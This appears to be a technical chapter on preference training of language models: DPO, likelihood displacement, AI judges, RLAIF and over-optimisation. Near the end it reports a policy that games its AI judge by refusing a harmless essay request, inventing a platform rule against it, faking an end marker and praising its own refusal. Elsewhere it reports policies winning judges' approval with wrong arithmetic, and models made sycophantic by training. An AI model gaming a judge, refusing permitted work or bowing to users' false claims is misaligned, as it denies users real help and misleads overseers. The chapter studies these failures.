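The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, connects rewards to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ as

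$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters here. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_c)-\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)\big)$$

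This is the loss Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward model, except that each answer's score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. This score is called the implicit reward.

The derivation of DPO assumes that a single number per answer can explain people's choices. The loss also treats a narrow preference the same as an overwhelming one. Lambert notes that several variants of DPO try to correct this by using more detailed labels than "better" and "worse".

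### One pair in numbers

For a pair of explanations of Maya's apples, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because the policy is initially identical to the reference model and both log-ratios are 0. If training raises the chosen explanation's log-ratio to 2 and lowers the rejected one's to −1, the margin becomes $0.1\times(2-(-1))=0.3$ and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55.

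Now suppose the log-ratios are −3 and −6. The margin is still $0.1\times(-3-(-6)) = 0.3$, so the loss is still 0.55. But a log-ratio of −3 means the chosen explanation has become about 20 times less likely.

The table shows where the probability goes if each explanation starts at 10%. Whole answers normally have much lower probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | Loss |
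|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| +2, −1 | 74% | 3.7% | 22% | 0.55 |
| −3, −6 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 99.5% | 0.55 |

In the last row, the policy now almost always writes something other than the two explanations, and the pair contains no information about whether that output is any good.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall during training even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can be harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

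Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time, each containing a statement for the model to agree or disagree with in one word. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more practical and more worrying case, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%.

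The gradient helps to explain how this can happen. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, one DPO step follows

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, but both changes act on the same parameters. If the two answers are similar, lowering the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. The remaining update is in the direction in which the answers differ, and another answer may lie further along that direction than the chosen one.

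In a simplified picture, words lie on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The step from "Never" to "No" is +0.5, which is towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues explain the shift in a similar way, but they use the many-dimensional vectors that a model assigns to its tokens. Earlier explanations attributed the shift to limited model capacity or interference between training examples, but neither is necessary, since the shift occurs with a single prompt and one-word answers.

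According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the logarithm in the loss is another cause. It gets steeper as a probability approaches zero, so lowering the probability of an already unlikely rejected answer changes the margin more than raising the chosen answer's probability by the same amount. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, even if the chosen answer's probability also falls. If the combined probability of the two falls, the lost probability goes to answers outside the data.

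Because the loss looks normal throughout, a developer has to track the two implicit rewards separately. The standard code already computes them. In the worked example, the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses would be +0.2 and −0.1 in the good case, and −0.3 and −0.6 in the bad one.

One remedy is to remove pairs whose answers are too similar. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes from the text so far. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of these embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

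$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

and a higher score means a more similar pair. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the collapse in refusals. It worked better than another common remedy, which adds an SFT term to the loss so that training also rewards the chosen answer's probability directly.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a term meant to keep the chosen answers probable, and they largely kept their probability. The study had no run without the term, so it's unclear how much of a drop the term prevented. The model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target, so keeping the chosen answers probable doesn't protect all of the model's other abilities.

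*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss so that the pull towards the reference model strengthens as a chosen answer loses probability. Under ordinary DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.21% under the revised loss.

A steadier probability doesn't guarantee a better model, though. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a 2026 comparison by Li found that none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons. Lambert also thinks the choice of variant matters far less than the starting model and the data.

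Displacement matters most where good answers are rare. When probability shifts away from one clear explanation of Maya's apples, it may go to another clear explanation, but any probability taken from the correct answer, 7, goes to a wrong number. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies had found that DPO tended to reduce performance.

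### Where pairs come from

Labelled pairs originally came from human annotators, whose time is the main expense. If each comparison takes three minutes, labelling a set the size of Stiennon and colleagues', with 65,000 comparisons, takes 3,250 hours with one annotator per comparison. The advantage is that the developer knows the annotators' expertise and the instructions they followed.

If a product already shows users two drafts and records which one they keep, collecting their choices can cost almost nothing. These choices also reflect real requests. But a user may pick a draft because it appeared first or looked longer, and the log doesn't record the reason. The developer also needs enough traffic and permission to train on the data.

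Stronger models can both write the answers and label them. For Tülu 3, larger models wrote answers to 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the GPT-4o labels at about $10,000, or just under four cents per prompt. Generating the answers, many of which came from models with around 70 billion parameters, took further computation.

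The recipe that needs the least computation uses no judge. A larger model writes every chosen answer, a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, and the developer assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Geng and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to write the chosen answers, and generating their data took about 6% of the computation that Tülu 3's recipe used for this step. The assumption is sometimes wrong for individual prompts, but it matched GPT-4o's verdict 80.5% of the time.

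Using better models to build the pairs does not always improve the trained model. *Olmo 3* reports that when the team updated its judging pipeline with a newer GPT judge and stronger answer-writers, the trained model did no better than with the older data. The team suspected that all the answers were now good, which left little contrast within each pair. Including answers from weak models, and always using the worst answer as the rejected one, raised the average benchmark score from 55.4 to 57.4.

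### Learning from the difference

By the same reasoning, a model should be able to improve by training on pairs of mediocre answers that are worse than its own, provided one answer in each pair is clearly better than the other. Geng and colleagues call this the delta learning hypothesis, where the delta is the difference in quality within each pair.

The researchers first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer. A small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 per answer, and they then trained it on answers with only two or three.

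| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO with 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

When trained by imitation, the model moved towards using three headings. When trained with DPO, it learned that more headings are better and kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis but also shows its danger, because the pairs contained no information about when to stop adding headings.

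The effect also appeared in ordinary post-training. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They trained it on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one. The trained model averaged 63.4, although Qwen 2.5 3B averaged only 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave an average of 63.0.

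They also proved a version of this result for logistic regression, a simple classifier, but not for language models. The proof represents the perfect classifier and two flawed teachers as directions in space. The better teacher is closer to the perfect direction, so the step from the worse teacher to the better one always has a component in that direction. The teachers' mistakes add a sideways component, but in a space with many dimensions this rarely lines up with the student's own mistakes, so a limited amount of training helps with high probability.

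Training the Tülu model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers over those of the 32B or 14B Qwen models made it worse. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell during training. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, performance rose with the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, as scored by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, and then levelled off.

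*Olmo 3* applied the idea to reasoning. The team took 200,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, science, safety and chat. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, both with their reasoning written out. The team filtered out chosen answers that covered unsuitable topics or showed signs of which model had written them. It did not filter the rejected answers, since errors in those might provide a useful contrast.

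It then compared two uses of this material on a 7-billion-parameter development model.

| Training | Average of 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More imitation of the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Imitating the chosen answers made the model worse on every benchmark. Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these tests, so its answers weren't weak in the way Geng and colleagues' were. The team guesses that its answers were still weaker than the examples the model had already been trained on. Adding the poor answers made the same text a useful training signal, although the model became worse at following precise instructions.

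The gains in mathematics conflict with the earlier findings about DPO and reasoning. The large gap between a 32B and a 0.6B model may be part of the reason, since Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests that DPO works better when the responses in each pair are clearly distinct. On AIME, DPO also increased the number of problems the model solved when given up to 32 attempts at each. This suggests that DPO did more than make the model likelier to give answers it could already find, but 32 attempts are few compared with the hundreds used in the dispute over RLVR. The Olmo team then used the DPO model as the starting point for RLVR.

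A larger model's answers tend to be longer as well as more accurate than a smaller model's, and a model trained on such pairs with DPO learns both differences. In a fifth of the pairs the team built for its chat model in this way, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The team dropped chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks somewhat at the DPO stage but made the answers easier to read.

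### A trait that no single pair contains

Length is easy to count and filter, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that Olmo 3's preference pairs also passed on sycophantic agreement, a trait that nobody could see in the pairs.

The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an order to admit the mistake. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed at about 32% through RLVR.

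The DPO data contained roughly 260,000 pairs. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, both answers went along with the user and differed only in quality. An AI judge found that the chosen answers endorsed the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one of the two answers accepted a false premise, it was the chosen answer in 10.6% of cases. A person reading the pairs would have concluded that they discouraged sycophancy.

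The cause was the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B gave way to objections 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues trained a student on only the half of the data that these two models wrote, its rate rose to at least 35%. When they reversed the labels on that half, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Reversing the labels is not a cure, however, since accuracy on the full set of questions also fell from 56% to 39%, partly because the reversed model often failed to give a readable choice.

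When the training was repeated with 15 pairs of teachers from three model families, the log of the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. One explanation comes from the DPO formula. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the implicit reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. The policy then moves towards whatever distinguishes the first model from the second, including differences in how they would behave in conversations that are not in the data.

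Filtering did little, apparently because the trait is spread thinly across the data. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs most closely associated with the change, according to the model's internal activity, didn't reduce sycophancy. Training on 75,000 pairs picked at random from the Qwen data was enough to reproduce the full effect.

Six other losses that contrast better answers with worse ones (KTO, two forms of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) produced rates as high as DPO's or higher, so the cause isn't DPO's particular loss either. Imitating the chosen answers alone produced 21%, less than half of DPO's increase.

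Contrast between the answers in a pair doesn't alone make a model sycophantic. Tülu 3's original pairs were written by a large pool of models and judged by GPT-4o, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11% to 7% after DPO. When the researchers had the two Qwen models rewrite the answers to the same prompts, the rate rose to 27%. A varied pool of models therefore looks safer than a single strong model paired with a single weak one. Measuring the models' tendencies beforehand would be an easy precaution.

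The evidence covers student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one kind of sycophancy, and objections that don't suggest another answer. When the user named a wrong option, the Olmo model gave in 97.5% of the time even before DPO.

### Which tasks suit fixed pairs

Fixed pairs make most sense when people have already made the judgements. A publisher with years of records showing which explanations its editors preferred has information that no verifier could supply and that would be expensive to collect again. Fixed pairs also suit a company's preferred tone in letters to customers, as long as that preference is stable. If the publisher's readers change, a model trained on the old labels will still learn the preferences editors had before the change.

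Fixed pairs also suit a small budget. DPO doesn't generate any text during training, whereas generation takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning on long answers. For reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo team used 20 machines to generate answers and eight to train on them, according to *Olmo 3*. A developer using DPO can also compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. DPO runs are simple enough to repeat with different data, which helps because the results depend so much on the data.

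Labelled pairs can provide a training signal when a developer can't safely let the policy try things out. For example, an assistant that changes customers' bank details can't practise on real accounts, and a realistic copy of the system may not exist. The developer can instead train it on stored cases, with the better and worse handling marked. The trained model still needs testing before it handles real cases, especially if the pairs concern refusals.

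### Why the pairs go stale

The policy changes during training and may start writing answers unlike any in the pairs, such as the long story about Maya's afternoon. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses the update one answer at a time and finds that an answer absent from the data receives no preference signal. In a real network, that answer's probability still changes because all answers share parameters, but no one has judged whether it should rise or fall.

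The training signal from each pair also weakens as the policy learns the pair. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)$ in the gradient falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.43 at a margin of 0.3 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. By then, the policy easily separates the two stored answers, but neither contains the mistakes the policy now makes.

DPO also weakens the safeguard against drifting from the reference model. The original objective penalises the policy for differing from the reference model on answers the policy itself generates. DPO never samples those answers, so it compares the two models only on the stored ones. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference model on every stored pair yet generate answers very different from the reference model's.

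If other models wrote the pairs, the mismatch exists from the first step. Lambert gives this as a leading explanation for why DPO tends to perform worse than methods that sample fresh answers. Adding more pairs of the same kind does not solve the problem. In the Olmo team's experiments, scores on a chat benchmark and a set of logic puzzles flattened or fell after around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while mathematics scores kept improving for longer. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs by testing the resulting models.

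A developer can check whether the labelled pairs have gone stale by comparing the policy's new answers with the stored ones. If accuracy on held-out pairs keeps rising while readers like the new answers less, the pairs no longer represent the choices that matter. The developer then has to stop training or collect judgements on the policy's current answers, which people can rarely provide as fast as the policy changes.

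## Training on the model's own answers ranked by an AI judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI judge to keep the comparisons up to date as the policy changes. But the policy is also trained on the judge's mistakes, which matter more the longer training runs.

### One round of training

Suppose the policy has written two explanations of the problem about Maya's apples. One has the child count out twelve apples and take five away, and the other sets up an equation. The judge's prompt contains the developer's instructions, the question and both explanations, and ends with something like "Preferred response =". *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. These probabilities show which explanation the judge prefers and how strongly.

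Judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues asked the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. If the counting explanation gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its final score is 0.7. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first by the same amount each time, the average is 0.5, which indicates no preference. Averaging removes the false preference, but it takes twice as many judge calls and can't show which answer is better if the judge responded only to position.

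Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. The largest chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. In those cases, the largest nearly always chose the first answer and the smallest nearly always chose the second, so a developer can't assume which position a judge will favor.

The judge's prompt also affects how often it agrees with people. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding eight worked examples to a more detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

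The next step is to update the model using the judge's verdict. With two answers, the preferred one can serve as the chosen answer in DPO. With a group of eight, GRPO can reward each answer by the share of the other seven that it beats. That takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, whereas scoring each answer separately takes eight calls to the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores. The updated model then writes the next set of answers.

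### Variants of the method

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI, named after the written principles that guide it. The model critiques and revises its own outputs in light of these principles (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). If one principle were that explanations shouldn't talk down to children, the model would look for condescension in its draft and remove it. An AI judge also compared answers, but the team trained the reward model on a mixture of AI and human preferences, so the project couldn't establish whether AI labels could replace human ones.

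In what Lee and colleagues call canonical RLAIF, the judge labels a set of answer pairs once, and a reward model trains on the labels. The labels are probabilities, such as 0.7 and 0.3, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores. Since the judge doesn't run during reinforcement learning, the developer can use a large one. But the reward model was trained only on the early policy's answers, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes.

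Direct RLAIF, or d-RLAIF, removes the reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 7 and 0.4 to a rating of 8, the answer scores 7.4 before rescaling. The judge must therefore score every answer the policy generates during training.

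Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, still trains on comparisons between answers but collects new ones during training. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the policy is updated with a loss such as DPO's. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing between two answers discards information about how much better one is. They tested ten judges and found that the judges' scores agreed with human preferences more often than their direct comparisons did on every task with usable results. The largest difference was for GPT-4 on harmlessness, where scores agreed 79% of the time and comparisons 56%.

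The calculation by He and colleagues may exaggerate the advantage of scores, though. For comparisons, they averaged the judge's accuracy across the two orders of the answers, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get 50%. Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing, as Lee and colleagues did, might have recovered a useful preference in some cases where the judge chose the first answer both times.

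A model can also judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had the policy score its candidate answers one at a time, then used the scores to choose which answers to pair for training. Because the policy is also the judge, the standard can shift as the policy learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the idea by using a frozen copy of the base model as the judge, which keeps the standard fixed.

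A model can improve by learning from its own judgements because its answers vary in quality, and recognising the best of several can be easier than writing an answer that good every time. Lee and colleagues tested this on helpful dialogue, using the same version of the model as the starting policy and the judge. People preferred the trained policy's answers 66% of the time. Self-judging is less promising where the model's errors come from a misunderstanding, because a model that misreads a question when answering may misread it in the same way when judging.

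### Comparing AI labels with human labels

In a study that first appeared in 2023, Lee and colleagues made the best-known comparison of RLAIF with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They started with the same small PaLM 2 model for both methods and trained one reward model on people's preferences and another on the preferences of a much larger PaLM 2 model. Human raters then compared the resulting policies with the starting model.

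| Task and training | Preferred to the starting model | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, RLAIF | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, RLHF | 73% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, RLAIF | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, RLHF | 64% | 61% |

The two kinds of feedback were about equally good on these tasks. On a third task, harmless dialogue, raters considered 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. Correcting for length didn't remove this difference, but it removed more than half of both policies' advantage on summaries, so human and AI feedback had both taught the policies to write longer summaries.

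AI labels cost much less than human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated six cents per comparison at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including the cost of judging each pair in both orders and writing out the reasoning, against 67 cents for a commercial annotation service. The estimate leaves out the cost of setting up the judge and of training human annotators.

Larger judges agreed with people more often on summaries, from 62.7% of the time for the smallest PaLM 2 model to 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. Lee and colleagues note that people agreed with one another only 73–77% of the time on the same dataset. That comparison favors the judges, however, because the researchers tested them only on pairs where the human annotators had been confident.

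Using the smallest model as the judge made little difference to the trained policy. People preferred the policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when a larger model was the judge, and the difference was not statistically significant. The figure rose to 74% when the same small judge scored answers directly, without a reward model.

The study showed that AI labels could replace human ones on everyday writing tasks, but its models were small by current standards, and it didn't test training a policy against a judge for much longer. Researchers have since questioned whether a developer with access to a strong judge model should use it as a judge.

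### Why not imitate the judge instead?

A model that can judge answers can usually write them too, so *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared RLAIF with SFT on a strong model's answers. Earlier projects had often used GPT-3.5 to write the SFT answers and the stronger GPT-4 as the judge, so some of the gain credited to RLAIF might have come from using a stronger model.

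The results supported this suspicion. After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, RLAIF with GPT-4's feedback raised win rates on an instruction benchmark, often by more than ten percentage points. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better for every base model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and provided the feedback, RLAIF added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave similar results.

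A simplified example from their paper shows how this can happen. There are 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Imitation moves the student to around the 80th percentile. RLAIF can favour only the best of the student's own attempts, and few of those may reach the 80th percentile. Once the student regularly writes answers above the teacher's level, RLAIF can overtake imitation.

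Two features of the experiment limit how far the result extends. The researchers paired each teacher's answer with one from the policy and collected all the pairs before running DPO. This pairing worked better in their tests than pairing two of the policy's answers, but they didn't repeatedly sample new answers during training, as online AI feedback does. GPT-4 was also both the teacher and the judge of the final results. It may have favoured answers that resembled its own, which would have helped imitation, although RLAIF also had the advantage of training on the same judge's preferences.

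The objection is still strong when a developer is training a small model and can use a much better model's answers. It weakens as the policy approaches the teacher's level. When the Olmo team trained their policy to imitate Qwen3 32B further, it got worse, whereas DPO on pairs that contained the same answers improved it. The objection doesn't apply to a developer whose own model is the strongest available, because there is no better teacher to imitate. Lee and colleagues' experiment with a model judging itself shows that such a developer can still make some improvement.

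### Random mistakes and systematic ones

A judge's random mistakes, like a verifier's, only weaken the signal. Suppose each comparison counts as +1 for the better answer when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong. A judge that is right 80% of the time gives an average signal of

$$0.8 \times (+1) + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$$

A perfect judge's signal would be 1, so the developer needs roughly $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many comparisons to get an equally clear average. The extra comparisons are affordable if each costs a few cents. Averaging over many comparisons may also partly explain why Lee and colleagues' smallest judge did so well despite agreeing with people only 62.7% of the time. If all its disagreements were random errors, its signal would be only about a quarter of a perfect judge's.

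Averaging more comparisons removes a judge's random errors but not its consistent biases. If a judge always adds a little to the score of longer answers, averaging leaves that preference unchanged, and the way the developer chooses pairs can then increase its effect.

For example, suppose the judge's score is an answer's quality plus half its length. Across the policy's answers, quality and length are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one. The table shows how much longer and better the chosen answer is than the rejected one on average, measured in these standard deviations.

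| How the pair is chosen | Difference in length | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Best and worst of eight | 1.27 | 2.55 |
| Best and worst of eight, when quality varies only a quarter as much | 2.55 | 0.32 |

Pairing the best and worst of eight answers makes the difference in length about 2.5 times as large. This is acceptable early in training, because the difference in quality grows by the same factor. Later, the policy's answers may all be about equally good, and the chosen answers then stand out mainly for being longer, even though the judge hasn't changed.

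Results from He and colleagues are consistent with this concern. On helpful dialogue, a policy trained by DPO on fixed pairs gave answers averaging 275 characters, compared with 654 for one trained on fresh AI comparisons. A third policy, trained on a judge's scores, averaged 379 characters and won almost as often as the second (88% against 90%), although it also used a different update rule. GPT-4-Turbo picked the winners, and it may itself be biased towards longer answers.

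The bias can also be towards shorter answers. In training for harmlessness, fresh AI comparisons reduced the average answer from 115 characters to about 45. A developer should track both increases and decreases in length, because very short answers may be unhelpful refusals.

### Self-preference and flattery

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that strong AI judges agree with people more than 80% of the time but favour longer answers and answers like their own. This self-preference directly affects the verdict when the judge wrote one answer in a pair and the policy wrote the other. If the policy wrote both, any bonus that applies equally to each answer cancels out, but the judge can still favour the answer closer to its own style, and training can push the policy towards that style.

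The effect on sycophancy is harder to predict. A judge that predicts which answer a user would like may choose one that agrees with the user's mistaken opinion. But Tülu 3 became less sycophantic after DPO on pairs that GPT-4o had judged. The variety of models that wrote the answers may partly explain this. Developers can instruct a judge to penalise agreement with false claims, but it can do so only when it recognises that a claim is false.

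A policy may also add text that praises its own answer. A person could easily ignore such text, but it can raise an AI judge's score, and longer training runs have produced extreme examples.

### Long training against a judge

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's scores from its judge keep rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. To study it, Liu and colleagues needed a second standard that was not used to reward the policy. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as this "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings from 0 to 9. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using GRPO with the smaller judges' ratings as the reward.

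Some of the judges gave a rating immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. All the policies trained on ratings without reasoning eventually earned almost perfect scores from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this failure. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the judge a rubric for each prompt prevented it.

Measuring the judges beforehand would not have predicted which ones would fail. In the table, 100 would mean perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b.

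| Judge | Agreement before policy training | Policies' results under gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Scores fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Scores fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 86.0 | Scores fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

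The third and fourth judges had almost the same agreement on stored answers but led to opposite results. Lee and colleagues had seen a milder version of this, when the less accurate of two reward models produced the better policy. Agreement on stored answers doesn't measure how a judge will handle the unusual answers that training produces.

The judges that copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning look successful on these scores, but all of the roughly 100 answers that the researchers inspected used the same strategy of refusing the request and justifying the refusal. For example, when a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters refused, claiming that platform rules forbade writing essays. It added a marker to suggest that the response had ended, praised its own refusal and invented a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

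The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark. The judging prompt had already warned against such tricks. The researchers rewrote it several times to target this one, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect the trick.

Reasoning judges therefore solved only part of the problem. Training the small judges to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning made them better substitutes for it, but they probably copied its weaknesses too. The policy then learned to give answers that exploited weaknesses shared by several judges. Judges that wrote longer explanations produced policies with higher gold-standard scores, but higher scores didn't guarantee better answers. The extra reasoning also took a lot of computing power, since the team used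 as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy.

*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) used a more routine check, evaluating the trained policies first with GPT-5-mini and then again with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same method had the highest average under both. This makes it less likely that the result depended on one evaluator's biases, but Liu and colleagues' Llama policy would have passed a similar test, and its problem was found only by reading the answers.

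### What happens when the judge is weak

Arithmetic problems have known answers, so researchers can use them to measure over-optimisation without a second judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school arithmetic problems. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on the judge's confidence that the solution was right. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 new problems.

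| Source of the reward | Solutions the judge accepted, before and after | Correct solutions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Check against the correct answer | No judge | 61% → 65% |

The judges accepted more and more solutions, but the policy didn't get better at arithmetic. Even the largest judge in the table accepted a solution that had the right three numbers, 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. Most of the mistakes were ordinary ones in fluent, confident solutions, unlike the elaborate deception in Liu and colleagues' study.

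Within each family of models, the larger judge held up better, but size was a poor guide across families. With a smaller policy, Wang estimated that a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters came to accept 37% of the wrong solutions it would initially have rejected. The share was 67% for a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters and 85% for an OLMo judge with 7 billion. A developer choosing a judge would need to test the particular model.

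This is limited evidence. Wang is the sole author, an AI agent ran the experiments, and each setting had only two to four training runs. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning, and no policy had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

It is still uncertain how much the policy's ability to exploit the judge depends on the judge being weaker than the policy. Wang reports that Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that the problem was worse when the judge was weaker, and that the policy exploited the judge sooner when it was weakened further. Wang found no such effect with a smaller judge, but that judge was about as good at the problems as the policy, so the result is weak evidence against the idea. Liu and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter policy could fool even strong judges such as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

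Researchers have proposed ways to make a weak model's job easier. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a weak judge reads a debate between stronger models before deciding. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticises the stronger one's answers instead of judging them. It may spot an unclear step even if it couldn't solve the problem, and the stronger model can use the comment to revise its answer.

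### Tasks that suit an AI judge

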